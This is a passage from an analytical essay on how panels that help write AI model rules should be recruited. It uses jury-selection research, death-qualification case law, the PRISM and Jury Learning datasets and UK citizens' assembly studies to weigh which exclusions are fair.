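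Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared.

This result is about the jury pool, so it doesn't mean that seating one Black juror removes a 16-point gap. A Black person in the pool may never sit on the jury but could still affect who does. For example, a prosecutor who uses a strike on that person has one fewer to use on a white candidate who seems sympathetic to the defense. Anwar and colleagues found that race had a much larger effect than the simple correlation between a seated jury's racial makeup and conviction rates would suggest.

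The study is strong evidence that a pool's makeup can change real decisions. It can't show which verdicts were correct, since juries can close a gap in conviction rates by convicting fewer Black defendants, more white defendants, or both. It also compares pools with no Black members to pools with at least one, so it reveals little about the effect of going from, say, three Black members to six.

### How mixed juries deliberated

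Court records can't show what happens inside the jury room, so psychologists stage mock trials. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Sommers recruited 200 jury-eligible people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty. They formed 29 six-person mock juries, 14 all white and 15 with four white and two Black members. Sommers put two Black members on each mixed jury rather than one because a person alone in a minority is more likely to stay quiet or give in.

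The participants watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Each then recorded a private verdict. They could see who else was on their jury but had not yet discussed the case.

On the all-white juries, 50.5% of people voted guilty, compared with 30.7% on the mixed juries. Within the mixed juries, 23.3% of Black members and 33.8% of white members voted guilty. If the white members had voted like those on all-white juries, about 42% of people on the mixed juries would have voted guilty. So about 8 points of the roughly 20-point difference came from Black members' own votes, and about 12 came from white members voting differently when Black members were present.

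The juries then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

| | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Case facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Juries in which someone mentioned racism | 9 of 15 | 5 of 14 |
| Juries in which someone objected to the subject | 2 of those 9 | All 5 |

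White participants accounted for much of the improvement. On mixed juries, they raised an average of 5.3 new facts each and made 0.7 errors, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 errors on all-white juries. Sommers suspected that sitting with Black jurors made white participants more anxious to avoid prejudice, but did not measure their motives.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about final verdicts, because only one jury, an all-white one, voted to convict. Eight mixed juries and nine all-white juries acquitted, and the rest did not agree in time. Every jury saw a Black defendant, so the results also can't establish whether mixed juries are fairer to defendants of different races or just more lenient.

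Peter-Hagene varied the defendant's race in *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation* (2019). Mixed juries discussed more facts than all-white ones when the defendant was Black, but the difference was not significant when he was white. Participants were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the white one, whatever the jury's makeup. Anwar and colleagues found the opposite for all-white pools in Florida. People who know researchers are watching may try harder not to seem prejudiced, so mock juries may be a better guide to discussion than to verdicts.

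Sommers also tested the effect of questions asked during jury selection. Half of the juries answered questions about racism before the trial, and the others answered neutral ones. Of the people asked about racism, 34% voted guilty, compared with 47% of the rest. A questionnaire meant to measure people's views can therefore change them. An AI developer that asks volunteers about the dangers of AI before a consultation could influence their views in the same way.

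The change in white jurors' votes depended on people seeing who else was in the group. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study ranked answers individually, so leaving out a group would mainly have removed that group's own rankings. When a panel meets, leaving out a group could also make the other members less careful.

### Changed minds and unchanged verdicts

Persuading some members of a group does not always change its decision. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a *Journal of Politics* blog post by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly assigned several thousand Americans to six-person mock juries. The juries decided how severely to punish a company whose conduct had led to an injury. In one case, a secretary's computer had exposed her to harmful radiation.

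People of color in the study generally wanted harsher punishments. After a first round of discussion, jurors of all races privately preferred harsher punishments if their group included more people of color. Yet juries with more people of color did not reach harsher verdicts than all-white juries.

Jurors of color were usually outnumbered, but that only partly explained why they had less influence on verdicts. When a white juror disagreed with the rest of the group, the verdict tended to move further toward that juror's view than it did toward the view of a juror of color who disagreed just as much. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that the disadvantage of holding an unusual view was about 50% larger for jurors of color. They are studying transcripts to see whether white jurors speak earlier or repeat their preferred verdict more often.

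This is a reason to judge a panel by its decision rule as well as its members. A jury must agree on a single verdict, so members with a minority view have to persuade the others or hold out. Under the group-aware consensus score that Anthropic used, an opinion group could block a statement without persuading anyone. But the experiment was about punishing companies, and a group discussing a chatbot's behavior may divide along lines other than race.

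### Early evidence from AI: Jury Learning and PRISM

Before chatbots became popular, researchers faced a similar problem with software that detects abusive comments. Several people label each comment as toxic or not, and the software usually learns the majority's answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that instead lets a user choose whose judgment counts.

Their model learns to predict how each individual labeler would judge a new comment. The user specifies a jury's makeup, such as six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with labelers who match that makeup, predicts their judgments and combines those judgments into a decision.

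Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to judge comments. Their juries contained 2.9 times as many non-white people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. This change in makeup altered 14% of the decisions.

The jurors' judgments were predictions, although the system's average error in predicting individual opinions was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The 14% figure also comes from juries that the moderators designed to be different, and a modest correction to a sample would probably change fewer decisions. The system can find the smallest change in a jury's makeup that would reverse a decision. A developer could use the same idea to find which of its rules depend on a few seats.

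For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. Of these, 1,396 had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Developers have since replaced those models, so the rankings are now only of historical interest, but the data can still show how the choice of raters affects which model ranks highest.

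The models' ranks depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places among people from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among people from Africa. Some of this movement was probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, preferences were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so replacing a few raters could change the order.

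The raters' backgrounds also affected what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Excluding a group from a panel that chooses its own subjects may therefore remove the questions its members would have raised, as well as their votes.

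### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a US sample matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Each group chose the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how much the whole sample liked that model. They did the same with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

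Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample rated poorly. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. People outside a restricted group tended to be worse off when that group made the choice.

All-white groups made choices that were slightly better for the sample as a whole than those of representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. This can happen when a majority and a minority want different things. Suppose 70% of people rate model X at 80 and the other 30% rate it at 50, while everyone rates model Y at 70. X has an average of 71 and Y an average of 70. A panel drawn only from the majority will always choose X, although the minority would be 20 points better off with Y. A mixed panel will sometimes choose Y. Average satisfaction can therefore be high even when decisions are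 consistently worse for a group that had no say in them.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. When participants in the US sample saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Better recruitment would not remove these differences in preference, but it could help developers see where people disagree.

### Where preferences differ and where they don't

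A panel's makeup probably matters least for broad rules about quality. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, the average scores were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little variation. If a missing tenth of the population rated factuality at 60, an average of 88 would fall to about 85, and no developer would drop the rule. Participants agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

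*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed the same participants' written instructions for an AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. The answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still have cared about it.

People who agreed on truthfulness did not always mean the same thing by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. These demands can conflict when experts agree on something that a large part of the public rejects. So a panel's makeup could have little effect on whether the document includes a rule about truthfulness but a large effect on what the rule requires.

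Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A developer could use that distinction to settle some disagreements without siding with either group, for example by making a model impersonal unless the user asks for warmth. The distinction is less useful when one person wants the model to refuse a request that another person wants to make.

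Two people who independently coded a 10% sample of these answers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Another coder could therefore have arrived at a somewhat different figure than 49%, but the gap between truthfulness and the other values is large.

These patterns fit OpenAI's 2025 study, in which participants largely agreed with its Model Spec on honesty and disagreed mainly about the limits of acceptable speech. Recruiters who can correct only a few gaps should therefore start with the groups most likely to differ on political, sexual and religious content, on a model's personality, and on when it should refuse.

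### Differences by country and familiarity with AI

Models may fit the values of some countries better than others. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares the advice of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with local answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. On average, the models' advice was more individualist than local opinion by 1.85 points in Nigeria, 0.82 in India and 0.68 in Germany, but less individualist by 0.43 points in Japan.

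The paper concludes that the models push harder in the wrong direction the further a society is from Western individualism. Nigeria fits this pattern well, India less so. India's survey score (2.08) was almost as collectivist as Nigeria's (1.94), but its gap was less than half as large and not much bigger than Germany's. The comparison also doesn't measure what people want from a chatbot. Someone who believes in obeying their parents may still prefer a model that sets out both sides of a family dispute.

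People in different countries can also support the same principle but understand it differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which participants broadly agreed that accessibility was important. In discussions of AI in education, Nigerians took it to mean the quality of the output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean personalization, a difference that a vote on the word "accessible" would have hidden.

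Larger datasets could give more precise comparisons. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Meta dataset of 15,000 people recruited through YouGov in five countries. At an average of 3,000 people per country, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be under 2 percentage points, compared with about 16 points for the smaller national groups in OpenAI's study. That would be enough to detect most differences that matter, at least among people who join survey panels.

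The evidence on familiarity with AI, the trait Anthropic screened for in 2023, is weaker. Gillespie and colleagues, whose research Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarize, found that men, younger people and people with more education trusted AI more. But understanding of AI, perceived risks and benefits, and confidence in institutional safeguards explained more of the variation in trust than these demographic traits did. This suggests that a familiarity screen could change a panel's attitudes even if its demographics stayed balanced. It does not show that people unfamiliar with AI would write different rules, since people who trust AI to different degrees can still agree that it should tell the truth.

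PRISM offers a way to start testing whether a panel's makeup changes its decisions. About 150 PRISM participants, or 10%, said they were not at all familiar with language models. Researchers could compare this group's ratings and written instructions with everyone else's, after adjusting for age and education. But all 150 were English speakers who used Prolific, so they may have little in common with people who rarely go online. OpenAI could run a related test on its 2025 rankings by leaving out one country or group at a time and checking which proposed rule changes the remaining rankings still support.

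### Whom people choose to represent them

People might object to a group's absence from a panel even if including it would not have changed the panel's decision. The UK experiment by Kalayci and colleagues, mentioned earlier, addresses part of this issue through two surveys using invented assembly candidates.

In the first experiment, 1,151 respondents chose one candidate from each of five pairs for a general-purpose assembly and five pairs for an assembly on climate change. The profiles showed seven demographic traits, plus party for the general-purpose assembly and climate concern for the climate assembly. In the second experiment, 576 people chose from ten pairs for a climate assembly, and the profiles showed both party and climate concern.

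A computer generated the profiles so that each candidate had a 50% chance of matching the respondent on each trait. This kept common traits from having an advantage over rare ones. To measure how much a trait mattered, the researchers compared how often each respondent chose candidates who differed from them on that trait with how often they chose candidates who matched. The average effect of a mismatch on trait $a$ is

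$$\tau_a = \frac{1}{N_a} \sum_{i} \left( \bar{Y}_{i,\text{differs}} - \bar{Y}_{i,\text{matches}} \right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the fraction of such candidates that respondent $i$ chose, and $N_a$ is the number of respondents who saw both kinds. If a respondent chose three of the four candidates who shared their party and two of the six who didn't, their own effect would be 33% minus 75%, or −42 percentage points.

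By this measure, party and climate concern outweighed every demographic trait. Age and region generally came next, while disability and type of area mattered less. The traits varied at random, so the differences within each task are good evidence of what influenced respondents' choices.

Some demographic traits mattered more to particular groups. In the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to select a candidate from a different age group, compared with 10 to 12 points for older respondents. Women were 12 points less likely to select a candidate of a different gender, and men were 5 points less likely. Kalayci and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, but they suggest that the average effect of a trait can understate its importance to people who are often missing from assemblies. Young people, for instance, are among those most likely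 to drop out.

The age effect for the youngest respondents fell to 12 points in the second survey, possibly because people use age to guess a candidate's opinions and rely on it less when they can see those opinions. The two surveys had different respondents, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Demographics also matter. Kalayci and colleagues tested how well simple rules could predict the choices of respondents whose data they had set aside. In the general assembly, predicting that respondents would choose the candidate from their own party was right 63% of the time. Predicting that they would choose the candidate who matched them on more of the eight traits, all weighted equally, was right 67% of the time. Party was the most important single trait, but the others together were more informative.

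A rule that gave each trait its own weight did better still, at 73%. This somewhat supports algorithms such as Ebadian and Micha's, which treat similarity as distance. But distance is the same in both directions, whereas people's judgments were asymmetric. Respondents who were very concerned about climate change strongly preferred candidates who were equally concerned, while those who were fairly concerned did not have a comparable preference for their own level over a higher one.

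When the second survey asked what else would help measure representation, the most common theme was qualities that no census records, such as listening, openness and honesty, which 27 people mentioned. Another 22 mentioned income, class or other aspects of economic position. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the question, so the answers provide ideas but don't measure public opinion.

### What demographic quotas missed

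Kalayci and colleagues tested whether quotas on other traits could balance a panel's views on climate change. They used four methods to draw panels of 40 people from the first survey's respondents, with 250 panels per method. For the three methods with quotas, they used the LEXIMIN algorithm and let each group be one seat above or below its target.

They measured error by comparing the panel's mix of opinions with the pool's. If $n_\ell$ is the number of panel members at concern level $\ell$, and $p_\ell$ is the share of the pool at that level, the error is

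$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell} \left| \frac{n_\ell}{40} - p_\ell \right|$$

This is called the total variation distance. It is zero when the two mixes are identical. Multiplying it by 40 gives roughly the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool. In the pool, 37.8% of people were very concerned about climate change, 43.5% fairly concerned, 14.9% not very concerned and 3.7% not at all concerned. A panel with 17, 18, 4 and 1 members at those levels would have a distance of about 0.06, or 2.5 seats.

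| How the panel was drawn | Mean error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no quotas | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on demographics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Quotas on demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Using quotas to fix each party's share of the seats removed little of the chance variation, even though party and climate concern were related. In the pool, 69% of Green supporters were very concerned, compared with 15% of Reform UK supporters. But supporters of most parties held a wide range of views, and by the published counts, party accounted for only about 11% of the variation in whether people were very concerned.

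Even the direct quota left some error, because the pool's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of seats and the quotas allowed some leeway.

This test has an important limit. A random draw from the pool is correct on average and errs only by chance, whereas the main problem in a real assembly may be that concerned people are more likely to volunteer. The counts of party and climate concern can be used to calculate how well party quotas would correct for uneven volunteering. If Green supporters volunteered three times as often as everyone else, whatever their level of concern, the very concerned would make up 44% of volunteers instead of 38%, and party quotas would restore the correct share on average. But if very concerned people in every party volunteered twice as often as others, they would make up 55% of volunteers, and party quotas would reduce this only to about 53%.

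A party quota therefore helps correct self-selection by party but does almost nothing about self-selection by concern. Quotas on age and party would likewise do little to correct an excess of AI optimists across ages and parties.

### Whether outsiders accept a panel's decisions

Kalayci and colleagues summarize several studies of whether people accept what a whole panel decides, which is a separate question from whom they would choose to represent them. Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) found that people who saw an assembly's members as "people like me" tended to regard it as more legitimate and were more willing to accept its outcome. This association could run in either direction, since people who like an assembly's recommendations may start to think of its members as similar to themselves.

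Paulis and colleagues (2024) and Germann (2025) varied what they told survey respondents about a panel's makeup. They found that an imbalance in demographics or attitudes can make a panel seem less legitimate, but the effect was not consistent across studies or respondents. Making a panel more closely resemble the public may therefore not always increase acceptance.

They also don't fit neatly with Kalayci and colleagues' finding that shared opinions matter more than most demographic traits. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions asked. A person may not care whether their own representative is disabled but still think a panel with no disabled members is unfair. One of Kalayci and colleagues' respondents doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability mattered for representing them personally but wanted the panel to include those groups.

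The wording of the UK surveys may also have affected the answers. Respondents first read that people who don't take part can be represented by "someone with a similar background and lived experiences". In each question, they were then asked who would represent them better as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. This encouraged them to look for similarity in a representative, when they might otherwise have looked for good judgment or expertise.

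All of these studies measure what people believe about panels or which members they prefer, not whether a panel deserves to be accepted. Suppose a panel excludes 5% of the population and adopts a rule that harms them. If everyone else approves, a survey will show 95% acceptance, even though the 5% who object have the best reason to. High acceptance is useful to a developer that wants people to follow or tolerate its rules, but it can't replace an argument that the selection was fair.

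Surveys on whether people accept a panel's decisions can also miss the people whom the panel excluded. Kalayci and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, and only eight of the 1,151 people in the first survey had no educational qualifications. A developer that wanted to know how excluded people saw its panel would need to survey them too. It could show a random sample of the public the same AI rules, telling half that the panel had included people unfamiliar with AI and the other half that it had screened them out. To separate approval of the panel from approval of the rules, it could also vary the rules at random and check whether people accepted the ones they disliked.

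## When it is fair to exclude someone for bias or ignorance

Judges remove prospective jurors who can't be impartial, and in 2023 Anthropic's project team screened out people who had not been following AI. Both practices assume that some people can't do the job. But jurors and people who help choose an AI model's rules do different jobs, so a good reason for removing a juror may not justify removing a panel member.

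### Applying a rule and choosing one

The case for treating the two differently has five steps:

1. It is fair to remove someone for an opinion only if the opinion would stop them from doing the panel's task.
2. A juror's task is to find the facts and apply a law that other people made.
3. Someone who will reach the same verdict whatever the evidence can't do that task.
4. A norm-setting panel's task is to help choose the rule, so its members' opinions about the rule are what the organizers are asking for.
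5. A fixed opinion that disqualifies a juror therefore doesn't, by itself, disqualify a member of a norm-setting panel.

Suppose a nurse believes that a chatbot should never advise anyone on medicine doses. If a patient sues a developer over such advice, and the law allows chatbots to give it with reasonable care, the nurse might find against the developer however careful it was. A judge could fairly remove the nurse from that jury. But if the developer asks a lay panel whether its chatbot should give such advice, the nurse's belief is an answer to the question. Excluding people who hold it would settle part of the question before the panel met.

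People who can't serve on a jury can usually still vote for the legislators who write the law. The public doesn't elect AI developers, so someone a developer screens out of a panel may have no other formal say in the rules for its AI.

The distinction between applying and choosing is a matter of degree. Jurors must interpret vague words such as "reasonable", and a panel may have to work within legal or technical limits it did not set. Death penalty trials in the United States are a good test of the argument because they have often involved both tasks. A jury applies the law to decide whether the defendant is guilty, and may then have a much freer choice between life imprisonment and death.

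### How courts treat jurors who oppose the death penalty

Death qualification is the removal of prospective jurors because they would not impose a death sentence. In 1960, Illinois let prosecutors remove anyone who opposed capital punishment or had "conscientious scruples" against it. At the murder trial of a man named Witherspoon, the judge wanted to get "these conscientious objectors out of the way", and the prosecution removed 47 people, nearly half the pool. Only five of them had said they would never vote for death. One woman was removed after saying she would not like to be responsible for deciding somebody should die.

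In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence imposed by a jury from which opponents of capital punishment had been excluded. Illinois gave jurors no rule for choosing the penalty, so an opponent could choose as properly as a supporter. The Court wrote that a jury making this choice must "express the conscience of the community". In 1966, 42% of Americans favored the death penalty for convicted murderers and 47% opposed it, so a jury made up entirely of supporters could not speak for the community.

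The Court left Witherspoon's conviction in place because it found too little evidence that the jury was biased about guilt. It said states could still remove people who made it "unmistakably clear" that they would vote against death whatever the evidence, or that their views would stop them from judging guilt fairly. Justice Douglas would have let even people who would never vote for death serve, arguing that a defendant in a merciful community should have the benefit of its mercy.

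The Court relaxed the standard in *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985). A judge may now remove a juror whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" the performance of a juror's duties. The Court explained that sentencing juries no longer had unlimited discretion, since many had to answer specific questions, often about facts, and the answers determined the sentence. A juror who refused to answer truthfully would be failing to apply the law, even if that juror could imagine voting for death in another case. As juries lost discretion over the sentence, the Court gave judges more room to exclude people for their opinions.

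The newer standard also leaves more to a judge's impression. At Witt's trial, a prospective juror named Colby said she was afraid her beliefs about the death penalty would interfere with her serving, and she thought they would interfere with judging guilt. The judge told her to step down. The defense lawyer did not object or ask her to explain. The Supreme Court upheld the removal and ruled that the judge did not have to state a reason for it.

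### Whom death qualification removes

Excluding people for one opinion can change a jury's makeup in other ways. Fitzgerald and Ellsworth found that death qualification excluded about 15% of white people and 25% of Black people, according to Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification*. The American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the death penalty, says in *Fatal Flaws* (2025) that the practice also disproportionately removes women and followers of certain religions.

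The effect is largest for people who belong to more than one of these groups. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* describes Gau's study of 12 capital trials in Duval County, Florida, between 2010 and 2018, in which death qualification removed over 40% of Black women and 16% of white men. In *Racialized Impacts of Death Disqualification in Duval County, Florida* (2021), Gau calculates that death qualification and prosecutors' peremptory strikes together excluded two-thirds of the Black women who were otherwise eligible and willing to serve, compared with 31% of the white men.

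This can happen without anyone intending it, and a question about attitudes to AI could have a similar effect on any group that is more skeptical of AI.

### How the remaining jurors differ

Jurors who pass death qualification also seem more willing to convict. *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict* (Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth, 1984) reviews earlier studies that support this. In one, Goldberg gave 200 college students short descriptions of 16 cases. Students with no scruples about the death penalty voted to convict in 75% of cases, compared with 69% for those with scruples. Zeisel interviewed people who had served on real felony juries in Chicago and New York. To allow for differences in the strength of the evidence, he compared jurors whose juries had split the same way on the first ballot. In 10 of the 11 possible splits, jurors without scruples had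 voted guilty more often.

Both studies asked about scruples in general, which is a broader test than courts have used since 1968. Jurow came closer to the courts' test by asking 211 employees of one company whether they could ever vote for death. In one recorded trial, 44.7% of those who said they could voted guilty, compared with 33.3% of those who said they could not. In another, the figures were 60% and 42.9%. Only about 21 people said they could never vote for death, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

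Cowan and her co-authors ran a more realistic test. They excluded people who said they could not judge guilt fairly, then showed 288 others a two-and-a-half-hour video of a murder trial. People who could vote for a death sentence were significantly more likely to vote guilty, both before and after an hour of discussion in juries of 12. Nine juries contained only people who could vote for a death sentence, while ten also included two to four who never would. Members of the mixed juries remembered the evidence better and were more critical of the witnesses. They were also less satisfied with their juries, which is a reason not to treat participants' satisfaction as proof that a panel worked well.

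Attitudes to the death penalty might affect verdicts by changing how people interpret the evidence or how much of it they need before they convict, according to *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness* (Thompson, Cowan and colleagues, 1984).

Removing a minority may barely change the average vote. In Jurow's first trial, leaving out the 10% who would never vote for death raises the share of guilty votes from about 43.6% to 44.7%. But where a verdict must be unanimous, one juror can prevent a conviction. If 11% of eligible people would never vote for death, a randomly drawn jury of 12 has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them, and if 17% would not, the chance is about 89%. Death qualification, which excludes these people, should reduce that chance to nearly zero.

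### Lockhart v. McCree

An Arkansas judge removed eight people from Ardia McCree's jury because they said they could not vote for death under any circumstances. The jury convicted McCree of murder but chose life imprisonment. McCree argued that the removals had made the jury more likely to convict, and two lower federal courts ruled in his favor.

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. The majority doubted the studies because none of the newer ones used real jurors deciding a real defendant's fate, and only one tried to account for people who could not judge guilt fairly. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that death-qualified juries were somewhat more likely to convict, but still held that the Constitution allowed them.

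The majority said the right to a fair cross-section protects "distinctive" groups such as Black people, women and Mexican Americans, but not people who share only an attitude that would stop them from doing part of a juror's job. Those people can choose to set the attitude aside, it reasoned, and if they won't, they can still serve in other criminal cases. It also rejected the idea that a fair jury needs a balance of opinions, because the same 12 people could have ended up on McCree's jury by chance, and judges could not be expected to balance every jury by party, age and occupation.

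Justice Marshall, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the process was unfair even if each juror was impartial. The state had removed a group less likely to convict, and only in cases with the most severe penalties. He read the research as showing that between 11% and 17% of potential jurors could judge guilt fairly but would be removed. Researchers using different methods had reached the same conclusion, and no study contradicted them. Marshall also denied that deciding guilt was mechanical, since jurors in murder trials often have to judge how blameworthy a defendant was.

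Marshall proposed a milder remedy. A judge could ask prospective jurors whether they could decide guilt fairly, remove those who could not, and leave questions about the death penalty until after a conviction. If necessary, a separate jury could choose the sentence. The majority answered that Arkansas had a legitimate interest in using one jury for both decisions, partly because a second jury would have to rehear much of the evidence. Marshall thought the extra cost would be modest, since capital trials are rare and many never reach the sentencing stage.

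The *Lockhart* dissent is more persuasive on the evidence, and its remedy would have kept fair-minded people on the jury with limited added burden. But a developer can't rely on the decision even if the majority was right about juries. The majority treated sentencing differently because jurors there had more discretion and an unbalanced jury was a greater concern, and choosing rules for an AI model involves even more discretion.

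The majority's other reasons also apply poorly to panels. Asking panel members to set their opinions aside would defeat the purpose of consulting them. A person excluded from one jury can serve on another, but a developer may hold only one panel. Courts can't balance the opinions on thousands of juries, but the organizers of a single panel can balance its members' opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change. In *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court wrote that the Constitution requires an impartial jury, not a representative one, whereas a developer that says its panel speaks for the public is claiming that the panel is representative.

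### Campaigners, closed minds and confusion

One reasonable objection to admitting everyone is that committed campaigners could capture a small panel. Suppose 1% of a country's people belong to a campaign about AI, and half of them would accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Of 10,000 people invited at random, about 50 campaigners and 198 others would volunteer. The campaigners would make up 20% of the pool and, in a plain lottery, get about eight of 40 seats. That is about one short of the nine needed to block a recommendation that requires 80% support.

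Campaigners would distort a panel if they held 20 times their fair share of the seats, but not simply by holding some. An attitude quota could bring their number closer to their fair share. Random invitations also help, because a campaign can't decide which of its supporters receive one. If the organizers used an open online form instead, the campaign could send it to every member.

Citizens' assemblies tend to treat conflicts of interest differently from strong opinions. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform excluded serving politicians, who had a personal stake in how elections worked. Excluding ordinary members for their opinions is much rarer. Organizers can invite campaigners to speak as witnesses, which lets members hear their arguments without giving the campaigners extra votes.

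Almost everyone has some views they would not change for any reason, so excluding people on the grounds that such views make discussion pointless would rule out nearly everyone. Few people would reconsider a rule against helping someone abuse a child, and nobody would exclude them for it. Unwillingness to change one's mind is a problem mainly when it lets a few people block everyone else, and organizers can address that by changing the voting threshold or publishing a minority report.

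If organizers test for closed minds, they should test both sides. The *Witherspoon* opinion cites a North Carolina murder trial in which people with scruples against the death penalty were dismissed, but a man who felt a duty to sentence every convicted murderer to death was allowed to serve. A developer would repeat this mistake if it excluded people who would reject any AI model but kept those who would accept anything a model did.

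Confusion is a better reason for exclusion, because a person who misunderstands a question has not given an opinion on it. But understanding depends partly on how well the organizers explain the question, so a fair check would come after the explanation and cover only what the task requires. For example, participants could read a proposed rule and then pick which of two chatbot answers would break it. Anthropic's two screening questions came before any explanation and asked what people had read and discussed, which is only loosely related to their ability to understand a rule.

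### Six possible exclusions from an AI panel

The table applies these distinctions to people or accounts that a developer might want to exclude.

| Exclusion | Reason for it | Whom else it could remove | Milder remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and investors of AI companies | They could gain or lose money from the result | Contract workers; anyone whose pension fund owns technology shares | Exclude only the developer's staff and large direct shareholders; have others disclose their interests |
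| Organized activists | They could coordinate and win too many seats | Members of unions, churches and disability groups that have taken a position on AI | Random invitations, disclosure and a limit on their share of seats |
| People who reject AI altogether | They may refuse the task or block every proposal | Religious objectors; artists who have lost work; people harmed by automated decisions | Let members vote that a model should not do something at all; balance attitudes |
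| People who have never used AI | They may not be able to picture what a rule would do | Many older, poorer and less educated people; people without internet access | A demonstration, time to practice and a check afterwards |
| People who can't read the working language | They can't follow the material | Immigrants; less educated people in countries where the language is taught at school | Translation, interpreters and audio versions |
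| Duplicate or automated accounts | One person should not have several votes, and software should have none | People who share a connection or use assistive technology | A second try and a review by a person |

Duplicate and automated accounts are the easiest case, because removing correctly identified ones silences nobody. The hard part is not removing genuine participants by mistake, as with the bot checks discussed earlier.

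Excluding a developer's employees is also easy to defend, because it is based on their relationship to the company rather than their opinions. A judge would remove a juror who worked for one of the parties for the same reason. The rule becomes harder to defend as it expands to everyone with a financial interest, including a translator who is losing work to AI or a shop owner who relies on a chatbot to answer customers. A panel should hear about these interests because large parts of the public share them.

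Excluding activists is easier to justify when they are paid to promote a position than when they just support it. A lobbyist for a campaign or an industry group has a duty to an employer that could conflict with voting honestly. Someone who once signed a petition has only expressed an opinion, and a rule that excluded both would mainly remove people who care about the subject.

People who reject AI are the closest match to the jurors in *Witherspoon*. Only five of the 47 people removed there had said they could never vote for death. Many opponents of AI may likewise be willing to say which rules would make it less harmful. An organizer could ask, "If the company releases this model anyway, what should it refuse to do?" Someone who still declined would be refusing the task, and the organizer could reasonably give the seat to another person with similar views. The organizer should report how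 many people refused, since refusing is also a public response to the technology.

Lack of experience with AI is a weak reason for exclusion because AI also affects people who don't use it. An employer may use a model to screen a job applicant who has never opened a chatbot. Experts taught Snohomish County's assembly about AI, and a developer could do something similar with a short online demonstration.

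Organizers often create the language barriers that keep people out. Jurors have to follow live testimony together, so US courts can argue that they need a common language. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study didn't need one because they worked individually. Translating the prompts and answers would have cost money and might have changed some nuances, but it would have let more people take part.

### Who decides

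In a courtroom, one person usually asks for a juror's removal and someone else decides. In a challenge for cause, one side gives a reason, the other can object, and a judge rules. The transcript lets other people check the decision. The Supreme Court knew how many of the 47 people in *Witherspoon* had firmly refused to consider a death sentence because a court reporter had recorded their answers.

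These protections can fail. The defense lawyer did not challenge Colby's removal. A rule can also be used for a purpose it was not meant to serve. McCree alleged that prosecutors often sought the death penalty just to get a death-qualified jury, planning to drop the request after a conviction. The Court declined to consider this because the prosecutors in his own case had not dropped the request.

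It also matters which side has the power to exclude. McMurdie and colleagues explain that when Congress first wrote peremptory strikes into federal law, it gave them only to criminal defendants. The strikes protected individuals from the government. But prosecutors' power to strike jurors fully emerged after the Civil War, when Black Americans could in theory serve, and some prosecutors used it to keep them off juries.

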